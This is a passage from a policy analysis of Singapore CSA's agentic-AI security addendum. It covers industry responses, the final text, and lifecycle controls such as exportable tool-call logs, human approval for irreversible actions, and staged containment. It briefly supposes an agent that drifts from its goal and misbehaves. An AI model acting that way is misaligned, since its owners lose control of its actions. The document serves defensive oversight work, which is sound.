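|---|---|---|
| Supply chain security | Check the model and software libraries, and announce changes | Check the vendor and any tools the customer adds |
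| Limits on the agent's freedom | Provide settings that restrict its actions | Turn off payroll access and outside email |
| Secure MCP connections | Protect the servers it runs | Approve each outside server before connecting to it |
| Continuous monitoring | Record every tool call and let the customer export the log | Watch that log and its own mail system |

A table like this takes little effort to produce and would help a customer find gaps before signing. For example, if the vendor has no exportable log, the customer can't do its part of the monitoring.

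Other requests in the response were closer to CrowdStrike's commercial interests. The company recommended that CSA mention AI detection and response, a new category of security product, and encourage owners to consider platforms that combine security data from many sources. CrowdStrike sells both. It also advised CSA to keep the core guidance "product-neutral", which was better advice because an owner can monitor an agent with any of several kinds of product.

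#### The final addendum

CSA published the final text in June 2026. It contains something close to several of the requests:

| Request | Made by | Closest match in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| A baseline set of controls, with an enhanced tier for greater autonomy and impact | CrowdStrike | Baseline controls for every system, with additions that depend on its capabilities |
| Examples of vendors' and customers' duties | CrowdStrike | A label on each control naming the role responsible |
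| Recognition of security teams that supervise agents as a model use | CrowdStrike | None among the worked examples, which still cover coding, client onboarding and fraud detection |
| Guidance on adequate human oversight | AmChamSG | Human approval for high-risk or irreversible actions |
| Regular testing, especially after changes | AmChamSG | Periodic reviews, with OWASP's Top 10 for agentic applications as a reference |

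A change that matches a response wasn't necessarily caused by it. The separation of baseline controls probably comes from GovTech's framework, which distinguished baseline risks before CSA issued its draft. The reference to OWASP's Top 10 must be new, because OWASP released that list in December 2025, but neither the chamber nor CrowdStrike had asked for it.

The labels also don't fully specify which responsibilities belong to the vendor and which to the customer. If a control is the developer's job, a customer renting an agent still has to find out whether the vendor's developers have done it. Similarly, a requirement to approve irreversible actions specifies when a company should involve a person, but not how much time or information that person needs.

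CrowdStrike said the draft recommended routing agents' calls through a central gateway. The final text presents the gateway as an option for large organisations.

### The case for keeping the stages

The best argument for the lifecycle approach is that someone has to build the runtime controls before the agent runs. The company can't restrict a misbehaving chatbot gradually if its developers gave it only an on/off switch. CSA and FAR.AI mention MI9, a research framework whose six runtime controls include detecting when an agent drifts from its goal and containing it in steps. For the HR chatbot, a first step might be to block its email access while it continues to answer questions. That is possible only if the developers separated the email permission from the others during design.

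Early decisions are also easier to change. Before release, the company can keep the chatbot from accessing payroll by leaving out one connection. If the connection is included, other departments may depend on it a year later, and removing it could mean redesigning their work as well.

With the alternatives to lifecycle guidance, an organisation still has to decide who will install safeguards and when. OpenAI and Anthropic have frameworks that require stronger safeguards as a model's capabilities increase, which help a developer decide which safeguards a model needs. The system-theoretic analysis that Australia and its partners recommend is better than lifecycle guidance at finding dangerous interactions between working parts. CSA's addendum already combines approaches. A system's owner finds the dangers by examining capabilities and data flows, then uses the lifecycle stages to assign the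 work. CSA and FAR.AI's survey lists the addendum under threat modelling, with lifecycle controls as one of its features.

AmChamSG called the risk-based approach to the development lifecycle "appropriate and necessary". Its members have an interest in advice that fits their existing procedures, but such advice also helps security, because a company that already reviews software before buying and releasing it can add questions about agents to those reviews.

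The lifecycle stages need some changes to fit agents. A customer can't follow a vendor's development process, but it chooses the vendor, negotiates the contract, sets the agent's permissions, supervises the agent and eventually stops using it. The customer has the most influence before it signs, when the vendor could still lose the sale by refusing to provide exportable logs.

For an agent that changes while it runs, the owner could link each lifecycle stage to events as well as dates. The agent would return to design review when it gets a new tool and to testing when it gets a new model. It would form new memories too often to repeat a stage each time, so the owner would have to rely on fixed limits that apply whatever the agent remembers. Cancelling a contract would start the retirement procedure. CSA could add that procedure to the addendum in a page.
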